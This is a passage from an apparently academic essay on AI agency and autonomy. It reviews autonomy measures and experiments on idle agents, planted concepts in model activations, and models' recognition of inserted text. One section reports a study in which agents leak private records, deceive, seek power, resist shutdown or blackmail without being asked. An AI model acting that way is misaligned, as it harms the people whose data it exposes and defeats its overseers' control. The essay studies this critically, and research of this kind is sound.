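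An engineer can easily meet the bare requirement of acting unasked by writing a loop that runs a model every minute and tells it to do whatever it likes. The model would then act without a user's request, as an alarm clock does. The criterion is also too strict, because it excludes a witness who speaks only when a lawyer questions her, even though her answers are her own. Starting unasked shows that a user's request did not trigger an act. But the flies in the white drum also turned without any known trigger, and that did not settle whether the turns were their own.

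### What the typologies and scales grade

Fourie's typology sorts agents by kind and does not measure how self-directed they are. It classifies them as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. He calls three of them conventional, three contested and two controversial. A corporation is a collective, legal, non-human agent, which is a conventional type. An AI system that could itself be liable in law would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, which is one of the controversial types.

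Separating legal from moral agency is useful because the law can hold a thing liable without deciding whether it has a mind. But legal agency isn't evidence that a thing acts on its own principle. Companies can sign contracts and be sued whether or not they act on their own principle, and Fourie reports that philosophers have had much the same dispute about them. French argued that a company's rules and chain of command combine its members' intentions into a decision of the company's own. Velasquez answered that an act always begins with the members, and that the company only passes on and shapes what they intend.

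Degrees of self-direction are the subject of Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*. He points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete once someone has told it to, which does not show whether it would do anything if nobody did. His scale has six levels:

- **0:** the system does nothing without direct input.
- **1:** it reacts to explicit triggers.
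- **2:** it follows fixed rules or schedules.
- **3:** it adapts to its circumstances.
- **4:** it starts acting because of its internal state.
- **5:** it sets and revises its own goals.

Presgraves grades each system on seven aspects of agency, including memory, social behaviour and goal formation. He grades each aspect twice, once for when someone is using the system ("active") and once for when it is idle ("ambient"), and averages the results.

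| System | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test. An observer removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. Presgraves found that schedules triggered everything the three task agents did between tasks, so none of them passed.

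Only Airi passed, and its result depends on a debatable distinction. A timer wakes Airi regularly, but Presgraves does not count it as a trigger because it only gives the program time to compute, and the program's internal state determines how it uses that time. Wilson's locust experiments are a good example of this, since random pulses kept the flight rhythm going but could not have supplied its timing. Presgraves says that anyone who rejects the distinction would limit the affected grades to level 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's idle grades of 4, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's. The distinction may also be too permissive, because a program that woke every hour and displayed a random line from its memory would produce output that depended on its internal state and that nobody could predict from the timer.

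Presgraves, who developed Airi, was the only grader. He had used Airi for about eleven months but graded the other systems mainly from public documents, and he discloses all of this. The scores are therefore weak evidence that Airi differs from the rest. The finding that task agents are busy during a task and do almost nothing between tasks is more credible, because it agrees with how their makers describe them.

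Even with better evidence, the idle grades would mostly show what triggers a system. They would be little help in telling whether its behavior was designed, since a company could build a program to send its users unprompted affectionate messages.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency with detectors trained on a model's internal activity. The detectors would track three tendencies: keeping the same preferences across tasks, working without asking for help, and pursuing a goal despite obstacles. An operator could then use "agency sliders" to turn each tendency up or down by adding to that activity. They have not yet tested the approach. If it works, a system could, oddly, score higher on agency because someone outside was adjusting it, just as Taylor's physiologist could have made him very persistent while he remained a puppet.

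### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as something that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can apply this criterion without knowing what a system wants. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

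They illustrate the idea with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

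while choosing left gives it a chance of only 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. Once the mouse has learned this, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four.

Further changes reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify every decision and goal in a system, under certain assumptions. Real mice don't meet the most demanding assumption, that the agent learns about each change and always responds in the best possible way.

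A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reward. The finished program would keep its policy if its actions began to have different effects, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy.

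The criterion gives a similar result for animals that act from instinct. The fly that lays her eggs on a stapelia flower keeps doing so although her maggots will starve there, so in this respect she fails on her own. If such flowers became common enough, natural selection might produce flies that avoided them, and the fly together with the process that shaped her would pass. Dretske's trained rat passes on its own if it stops pressing the lever when pressing no longer brings food. This fits Dretske's view that learning makes the difference.

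Language models are harder to classify because they can often adapt without any change in their weights. Judged only by its weights, which nothing a user types can change, a finished model would fail as other finished programs do. But if an operator writes in the prompt that a command that used to save files now deletes them, a capable model will stop using that command to save its work. It passes for changes that someone can explain to it or that it can detect from the results of its actions, and may fail for others.

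The criterion is good at detecting outside direction. If someone crosses a marionette's strings, the puppeteer will compensate but the marionette won't, so the agent is either the puppeteer or the two together. The criterion cannot detect outside design, because it tests whether a thing pursues an aim, not whether somebody else gave it that aim. Ernie and the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start would both change their plans if they learned that those plans would have different effects, so both meet the criterion even though others designed them.

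### Autonomy in bits

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of autonomy in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008). They count a system as autonomous to the extent that its own present state, and not its surroundings, determines its next state.

Their measure counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin that has not yet landed has an uncertainty of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely possibilities has two, because log₂ 4 = 2. Let *S* be the system's present state, *S*′ its next state and *E* the environment. In its simplest form, the measure is

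*A* = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*) = *H*(*S*′ | *E*) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*).

Here *H*(*S*′ | *E*) is the uncertainty about the next state once we know the environment, and *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*) is the uncertainty once we also know the present state. Autonomy is the difference, the amount by which knowing the present state reduces the uncertainty further. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) gives the general version, in which *E* stands for the environment's last *m* states.

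Some simple devices show how the measure behaves:

| Device | Uncertainty about the next state, knowing the environment | Uncertainty left, knowing the present state too | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that copies its input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Device that flips a fair coin at each step | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clock with four positions, in an unknown position | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
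| The same clock, when *E* includes its setting and the time since | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

This thermostat is on whenever its last reading was cold and off whenever it was warm. Anyone who knows the temperature can already predict its next state, so knowing its present state doesn't help. The coin-flipper also scores zero, because neither the environment nor its present state helps predict its next state. This is an advantage of the measure, since treating unpredictability as autonomy would rank the coin-flipper highest.

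The clock moves forward one position at each step. The hand's current position fully determines the next one, and observing the room doesn't help predict it, so the clock gets the full two bits. If the environment includes where the maker set the hand and how long ago, knowing the environment is enough to work out the next position, and the score drops to zero even though the clock hasn't changed.

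Both scores are correct because the first leaves out the clock's outside design and the second includes it. The measure turns the old disagreement over the clock into a question about what to include in *E*.

### How much of the past to count

The same question arises for most real thermostats, which have a little memory to keep them from switching on and off constantly. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 20, and in between leaves it as it was. Suppose the room is between 18 and 20 degrees half the time, and the heating is then equally likely to be on or off. Someone who knows only the current temperature can be sure of the thermostat's next state half the time, and otherwise has to look at the thermostat, so it scores half a bit. The score is zero for someone who knows the temperatures back to the last time the room was below 18 or above 20, because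 that person can always predict the next state.

Albantakis found something similar in simulated agents, small networks that had evolved to find their way along a path. Some had evolved under conditions that required memory and some under conditions that did not. When she took the last four states of their sensors into account, those that needed memory scored about one bit and those that didn't scored about zero. But she thinks the extra bit was probably information the agents had remembered from their surroundings, and that it might disappear if she counted a longer history. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) also reports a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory.

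Albantakis warns that if *E* includes enough of the past, the measure may capture only random noise. For example, a device that flips a coin afresh at each step scores zero, but one that flips it once and keeps the result scores one bit, even if *E* includes everything that ever happened outside it. This is because the device's next state can be predicted from its present state but not from any history of the environment. The chance differences in wiring that Linneweber and colleagues found in fruit flies could score in the same way.

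Counting the whole past therefore comes very close to Kant's standard of independence from the past, because a deterministic system gets no credit for anything that its outside history settles. Only chance events that the system remembers can still raise its score. Those would not have satisfied Kant, and it is hard to see why a remembered coin flip should make an act more the system's own. Counting only the last few moments is much less strict, but it gives the clock a score of two bits.

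Another problem is that systems change their environment. The clock could also print its position on a paper tape at every step. If the tape counts as part of the environment, anyone who reads it can predict the next position, so the clock's score falls to zero even though the clock wrote the tape. When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend leaving the environment out and measuring only how well one state of the system predicts the next.

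In most real cases, the two sides influence each other, and observation alone cannot show which side produced a pattern. The causal version of the measure is meant for such cases, and it requires knowing how the two sides affect each other. With the clock, an experimenter could learn this by moving the hand and then altering the tape. If later positions depend on the hand and not on the tape, the hand controls them.

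Even with experiments, we cannot always tell how much of a result came from a system and how much from outside it. Pressing the button on a push-button lamp turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. If we know whether someone pressed the button but not whether the lamp was on before, we cannot say whether it is on now. Knowing only its earlier state does not help either if a press is as likely as not. The result depends on the combination, so we cannot divide it between the lamp and the person. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain a problem for their approach.

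Later researchers have tried to separate the information found only in the system's state from the information also found in the environment and the information available only from the two together. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to programs during training, including one that learned to collect food in a grid and one that learned to imitate a repeating pattern of actions. The approach can show how autonomy changes as a program learns, but researchers still have to decide what counts as the program and what counts as its environment.

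### Where a language model ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of the goal. They claim that we cannot apply any of these conditions without first choosing a frame of reference:

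- **Boundary:** a person using a stick can count as one system with it or as separate from it.
- **Source of action:** whether a causal analysis finds an agent can depend on which variables we put into it, as Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as though that were its goal, and a rock as though it wanted to roll downhill. We need some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
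- **Adaptation:** a program with a fixed rule for every situation adapts, in that it does different things in different situations, and does not adapt, in that the rule never changes.

Abel and colleagues do not offer a formal proof, but the clock supports their main claim, since it scores two bits in one frame and zero in another. They go further when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Some frames suit a question better than others. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, but the one relative to the carriage is the better guide to when the passenger will reach the buffet car. Similarly, saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one possible guide to choosing a frame, but leave the choice of guide to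 further research.

Enactivists would object to letting an observer choose the boundary. A bacterium makes its own membrane, so where it ends does not depend on an observer. This is a good reason to begin with the body when we study an animal, but it does not settle every case, because a spider also makes its web and senses its prey through it. Language models do not make a boundary, so somebody has to choose one for them.

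Where the boundary between a system and its environment is drawn can determine the system's autonomy score. Suppose a prompt lets a model do a job in any of four ways. The model picks one at random, with equal probability, writes down its choice, and sticks to it. If the written plan is part of the model and the prompt is the environment, the plan contributes two bits of autonomy, as much as the clock's unknown position. If the written plan counts as environment, it contributes nothing, because anyone who has read it can predict which way the model will do the job. The score also falls to zero if the environment includes the random number generator used to make the choice. Abel and colleagues report that the computer scientist Nan Jiang raised this possibility for learning programs, whose boundary could include or exclude such a generator.

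The model's earlier output seems to belong inside the system, as long as nobody else has changed it. A plan the model wrote, for example, serves as its memory, because a different plan would lead it to act differently. People use notebooks similarly, and Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. But a model's output is less secure than a human memory. It sits in the same text as the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the contents of web pages, and anyone with access to that text could rewrite it.

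The prompt counts as an outside influence because other people write it, but its parts play different roles. An operator's standing instructions are outside design, since they set in advance how the model should respond. A user's request is an outside trigger, since it starts a particular piece of work. Corrections the user sends while the agent works are outside direction. An agent that works for a day on a single request may therefore have no more outside direction than a dog let off its leash, even though the operator and the user told it what to do.

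Training is the most disputed part. To someone who doesn't know how a model was trained, its weights are like the clock's unknown position. They could have been different, and they stay the same from one step to the next, so the measure assigns the model an enormous number of bits. Someone who knew the whole training text, the procedure and every random choice could in principle work out the weights, and the measure would then assign no bits for them.

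Whether training belongs inside or outside depends on what we want to know. If we are asking whether anyone is steering the model now, training belongs inside, because it is over and can change what the model does next only if someone restarts it. If we are asking who settled how the model responds, training belongs outside, along with the company that chose the text and the rewards. In either case, a comparison of a model with a person has to treat training and upbringing alike. The model and the person can each score well above zero if both histories count as inside, but if both count as outside, they score only for chance events that have left a lasting mark on them.

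## Experiments on what language models do unprompted and treat as their own

Experimenters can change one outside influence on a language model at a time and watch what it does, though no experiment can decide whether the model's training counts as part of the model. They have removed the user's request, inserted words into the model's answers, and looked for harmful acts nobody requested.

### How training and prompts shape a model

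A language model begins as a network with billions of random numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it text that people have written and adjusts the weights to improve its prediction of each next word. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model never encounters the effects of its own output at this stage, so training doesn't reward it for distinguishing its own text from anyone else's. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains it to answer as an assistant by adjusting the weights towards answers that people wrote or preferred, or that a program verified. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone uses the model, it reads the prompt and gives each possible next word a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often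 the program picks unlikely words.

People outside the model design both stages of its training. The prompt and any later messages also influence it from outside, and someone can write words into its answers.

### Agents without a task

A model that acts only on request should have nothing to do without one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this with six models from four companies. A loop restarted each model whenever it finished and gave it back what it had just written. The agents could only keep notes in a memory and write to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start a conversation. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

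In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four it experimented on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Average messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
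| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

An o3 agent studied how ants find food and thought of a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it had no way to run, and found four bugs by tracing the steps. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first and reported this as an exciting discovery about itself. An Opus agent started from the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

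The agents had no assignment, but Szeider told them in the prompt that they were designed for continuous exploration, that they existed in cycles, and that "all activity must originate from you". An agent that explores, or wonders what it means to exist in cycles, is following this prompt quite closely. He used the same wording throughout, so his runs can't show what the agents would have done if he had told them less.

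The operator's replies also steered some runs. When the Opus agent brought in Gödel's theorems, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent concluded that finitude creates meaning. The Gemini agent chose emergence as its first topic after the operator told it that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free. That wording may not explain the choice, because the o3 and Opus agents also took up emergence, one through ants and the other through a mathematical game. The prompt doesn't mention emergence, so a likelier source is the large amount of writing about it in such models' training text.

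Every model received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why GPT-5 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human writing, and post-training could account for the differences between companies' models. But the evidence for stable differences is fairly weak. He set the temperature at or near zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4, at zero, varied the most. The Claude and Gemini agents wrote to the operator more often, so they received more outside influence. He describes no independent check on how he sorted the runs. Companies have since replaced all six models.

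The experiment is mainly evidence about outside triggers. It removed the user's request but kept the restarts, which triggered the agents just as a timer triggered Presgraves's companion program. A restart explains why an agent wrote something in each cycle, but not why it wrote about ants. The agents chose topics that no user had requested, as the flies in the white drum turned without a known cue. Outside direction was reduced but not eliminated, because the operator still replied to the agents.

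Szeider also asked the models to rate their experience from 1 to 10, then gave each model the others' runs as if they were its own past. Grok 4's ratings averaged 1 with its own runs and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. A model's reports about itself can therefore depend heavily on a record that another model wrote.

### A word the model did not choose

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model can tell when someone else has written its answer. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

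1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind.
2. Instead of letting it answer, he writes in a random word, such as "bread".
3. He asks whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.
4. He repeats the trial, but plants the concept of bread in the model's internal activity while it reads the sentence, before "bread" appears as its answer.
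5. He asks the same question. The model now answers more often that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason why the word came to mind.

To plant a concept, the experimenter needs to know what it looks like inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. If *a*(bread) is the first list and *ā* the average, the pattern for bread is

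*v* = *a*(bread) − *ā*.

Planting the concept means replacing the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + *s* · *v*, where *s* sets the strength.

He repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word significantly less often when he planted the matching concept, but only within a certain range of layers. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, he planted the concept of a random word instead, to check that the result was not due to just any disturbance. Planting the right concept after the inserted word did not have a similar effect, so it was not enough for the concept to be present when the model answered the question. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect more strongly than the other Claude models.

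To judge whether "bread" was its own answer, the model could have reread the sentence and worked out whether the word was likely, or it could have consulted a prediction it had already formed. The visible text was the same with and without the planted concept, so a calculation from the text alone would have given the same result in both cases. Lindsey concludes that the model refers to its earlier activations to make this judgment.

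This is good evidence that earlier activity matters, but weaker evidence that the activity is an intention. The planted pattern also changes how the model represents the sentence, and if the sentence seemed to be partly about bread, "bread" would be a natural answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence out, which shows that the planted concept had not overwritten the words. But people can copy a sentence while misunderstanding what it is about, so the check does not rule out this explanation.

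The experiment bears on outside direction because another mind supplied the model's word during the exchange. Without the planted concept, the model was usually right to disown the word. With it, the experimenter supplied both the word and the sign by which the model recognised its own words, and the model was more likely to accept the word as its own. Similarly, Taylor's physiologist pressed a button that made Taylor will to raise his hand, and Taylor would presumably say that he had meant to raise it. People make a related mistake even without such intervention. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported that people who chose one of two photographs and were then handed the other usually failed to notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. For both models and people, a sincere claim to have meant a word or action is therefore weak evidence of its origin.

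### How often models notice interference

In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might plant a thought in them and asked whether they detected one. To succeed, a model had to notice the planted thought before mentioning it and name it correctly. Opus 4.1 did this in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted. When he planted concepts without telling the model that he might do so, and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of them. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

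Other researchers have since found the same ability in models from other developers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the test extensively in large open models, but found that they could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models detected disturbances at a moderate rate, with no false alarms. These results make it less likely that the 20 per cent result was peculiar to Anthropic's models. They also suggest that some models notice only that something is odd, which is a much simpler ability than reading one's own thoughts.

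The 2026 study closest to the "bread" experiment is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its side of the conversation.

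Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned unaltered text. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text. Claude's was at best about 68 per cent, the average of 35 and 100, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A stronger prompt raised detection of altered reasoning to 95 per cent. But warning models about possible insertions beforehand also made them disown more of their own text.

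In 28 per cent of trials with an inserted earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, it more often reported the insertion but followed it anyway. By Frankfurt's standard, returning to the usual answer is better evidence that the model guides what it writes, because the model corrects a disturbance that someone else introduced. A strong habit of preferring independent games would be enough to produce this correction, even if the model did not recognise the text as foreign.

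Detection depended heavily on the style of the inserted text. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, and explicit detection fell when the inserted text imitated the target model's own answers. In longer transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that models responded to clues even less relevant to authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to identify programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting marks that the test software had left in another model's messages, and removing the marks changed its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

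In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in otherwise identical conversations. Opus 4.6 now did best, with a score of 0.80, meaning it would give a randomly chosen replacement a higher probability of being foreign than a randomly chosen original about four times in five. But when the researchers had models continue such conversations without asking about replacements, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on one, and they did so rarely.

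G. and Lindsey found a sign of recognition that does not depend on asking. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next word, using

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the words it might write next and *p* is the probability of each. Each of five post-trained models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in very small models and grew with size.

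They also found a simple mechanism that could explain at least part of this. The models track how surprising each incoming word is, and unsurprising words make them more confident about the next one. A model's own text is less surprising to it, so it could respond differently to that text without representing who wrote it. When someone asks directly whether text was inserted, the models use a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before they answer.

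These results show that a model's own report is a poor guide to whether someone else wrote its output. The model may fail to notice inserted text, accept planted text as its own, or deny writing something it did write because the work failed. A record of which program or person wrote each line is much better evidence.

### Harmful acts that nobody requested

An agent seems a better candidate for having an aim of its own if it does something that nobody asked for and its operator would forbid. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for such acts and tried to rule out other causes by definition. They call a harmful act misuse if someone gave the agent malicious input or tampered with it, and malfunction if the agent was unreliable. If the situation was benign and the agent was reliable, they call the act "intrinsic value misalignment" and attribute it to the agent's internal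 reasoning and values.

To find it, they listed five motives, such as saving effort, seeking power and resisting shutdown, and five kinds of harm, such as deception and leaking private data. Language models wrote 100 scenarios for each of the 25 pairs of motive and harm. Of these 2,500, 1,396 passed an automatic check that they were realistic and contained no harmful instructions. Each scenario gave the agent a role, a situation, software tools, and a safe way to deal with the problem. In one example, an agent summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital while the staff urge it to hurry. It can do the work with the tool it has been using, but decides to send the records to an outside service for faster processing.

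Across 21 models, the agents took the harmful action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios on average. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 10.7 per cent, and highest for a very small Qwen model, at 25.6 per cent. Leaks of sensitive data occurred in 41.5 per cent of the scenarios designed to produce them, and blackmail in 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o judged the agents' behaviour, and people who checked 60 cases agreed with it 95 per cent of the time about whether the harmful action had occurred.

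Chen and colleagues largely succeeded in excluding explicit requests to do harm. Their automatic check that scenarios were benign was imperfect, and people disagreed with it in one case out of five, sometimes because it was stricter than they were. But the prompt could still have caused the harmful behavior. It gave every agent a role and a problem to solve, and every scenario had to contain what the researchers call a "source of risky action", facts chosen because they might lead the agent to do the harmful thing. In the hospital scenario, these were the queue of patients, the impatient staff and the convenient upload tool.

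The researchers also wrote the motives into the scenarios, so a harmful act in a scenario about seeking power does not show that the agent wanted power. They read 20 harmful runs by hand, and in 16 the agent put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. In two others it misunderstood what it was permitted to do, and in the last two it kept choosing a risky tool that its task did not require. Those four look more like malfunctions than conflicting values, even by the researchers' own definitions.

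Their further tests with GPT-4.1 show how much the prompt matters:

| What GPT-4.1 had to do | How often it approved, chose or took the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the action was ethical | 3.25% |
| Choose between the harmful action and a safe one | 13.5% |
| Act in the scenario | 20% |
| Act, with an instruction to avoid unethical behaviour | 17% |
| Act as a cautious, risk-averse character | 17% |
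| Act as a bold, risk-tolerant character | 25.75% |

The first three rows suggest that the model often recognises an action as wrong but takes it anyway when it has a task to finish. The other rows show that changing a few sentences, without asking for harm, can make harmful actions considerably more or less common. The instruction to behave ethically prevented harm in about 8 per cent of the scenarios but introduced it in another 5 per cent. Varying the temperature hardly changed the rate of harmful actions, so they are probably not just the result of randomness in choosing the next word.

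The scenarios also differed. In 577 of them, none of the 21 models acted harmfully, while a fifth of the scenarios produced 63 per cent of all the harmful actions. Yet across the same scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted harmfully less than half as often as the worst models. The harm therefore depends on both the situation and the model, as with the push-button lamp. A fairer test of whether the behaviour is "intrinsic" would rerun each scenario with the same role and tools but without the tempting facts. If the agent still uploaded the records, the pressure would not be needed to explain the upload.

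Nobody steered the agents during the work or asked for the harmful action, so this experiment bears mainly on outside direction and on one kind of outside trigger. It does not show an aim that nobody assigned. The hospital agent's assigned job was to finish the summaries, and sending the records away was a bad means to that end. Samuel would have called the intention to send them a subsidiary one. The choice of means can still matter for responsibility, because the staff had asked for speed, not a breach of confidentiality.

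### Preferences and recognition that training supplied

The agent's willingness to trade privacy for speed also had earlier causes. Chen and colleagues count a model as compromised only if someone tampered with it, so they treat behavior from ordinary training as intrinsic. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a company needs to know what its finished model will do. But "intrinsic" then excludes only malicious design. The word would apply equally to the second Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed to be selfish, if we treated their programming as his normal upbringing.

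Training also shaped the abilities that seem to mark something as the model's own. Lindsey tested several models that had only the first stage of training, and none detected planted thoughts more often than it raised false alarms. G. and Lindsey studied a model whose developers had released versions from successive stages. Before post-training, its confidence was essentially the same for its own text and other models' text. After training on example answers, it was more confident about its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was also more confident about its own text in other positions. The developers did not have to train it specifically to recognise its own writing, so the effect may have been unintended, but it still came from training they had chosen.

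An experimenter can't remove this outside design by removing more of the prompt. Taking away post-training leaves a model that people have trained to predict human writing, and taking away that training leaves random weights, which produce gibberish. An experimenter could instead train two copies on the same text and feedback, starting from different random weights. If one copy then built projects and the other turned to philosophy, neither people nor the copies would have chosen that difference, just as Linneweber's flies did not choose their wiring.

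## Tracing the actions of deployed AI agents to their source

In early 2026, Wikipedia's editors blocked an AI agent called Tom after asking whether there was a human behind it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Tom's answer, posted on its own blog, that it had written the articles and chosen them. Laboratory tests have found such self-reports unreliable, so the editors could not have settled the matter by asking. Experimenters know what they put into a test, but anyone investigating an agent already at work on the internet has to reconstruct what went into it, usually from the timing of its posts, its configuration files, its operator's word, or the text it produced while working.

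### Telling people from timers on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened at the end of January 2026. Within days, agents there were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. But nobody could be sure that agents had written any of this unprompted. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let people post as any agent.

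Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

*CoV* = *σ*/*μ*,

where *μ* is the average gap between an agent's posts and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. To take invented figures, an agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours would score about 0.2. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average would still be 4 hours, but the score would be about 1.3.

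Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 55,932 agents active in the first fourteen days, only 9,838 had posted the five times Li required. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

"Autonomous" here means only that a timer, not a person, seems to have triggered the posts. A clock that struck every hour would score zero, the most autonomous score possible. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes one way regular posts can be produced. The researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, and a timer sent each agent a short directive every 20 minutes. The agent then worked through a seven-step checklist the researchers had written, beginning with replies to any comments on its posts.

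A high score is even harder to interpret. Lewis points out that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests, or because its owner's laptop shut down. Chance alone would also produce a high score. If an agent had the same small probability of posting at every moment, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts would equal their average, and it would score 1. Anything that acts in bursts scores higher, so the flies in the white drum would probably have counted as human-influenced.

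*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of a 40-day period. It classed 99 of them as irregular, yet these agents typically acted again within four minutes, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. This shows that a program can be very irregular without a person at the keyboard. It doesn't directly test Li's figures, since it includes comments, which Li left out because replies naturally come at irregular times.

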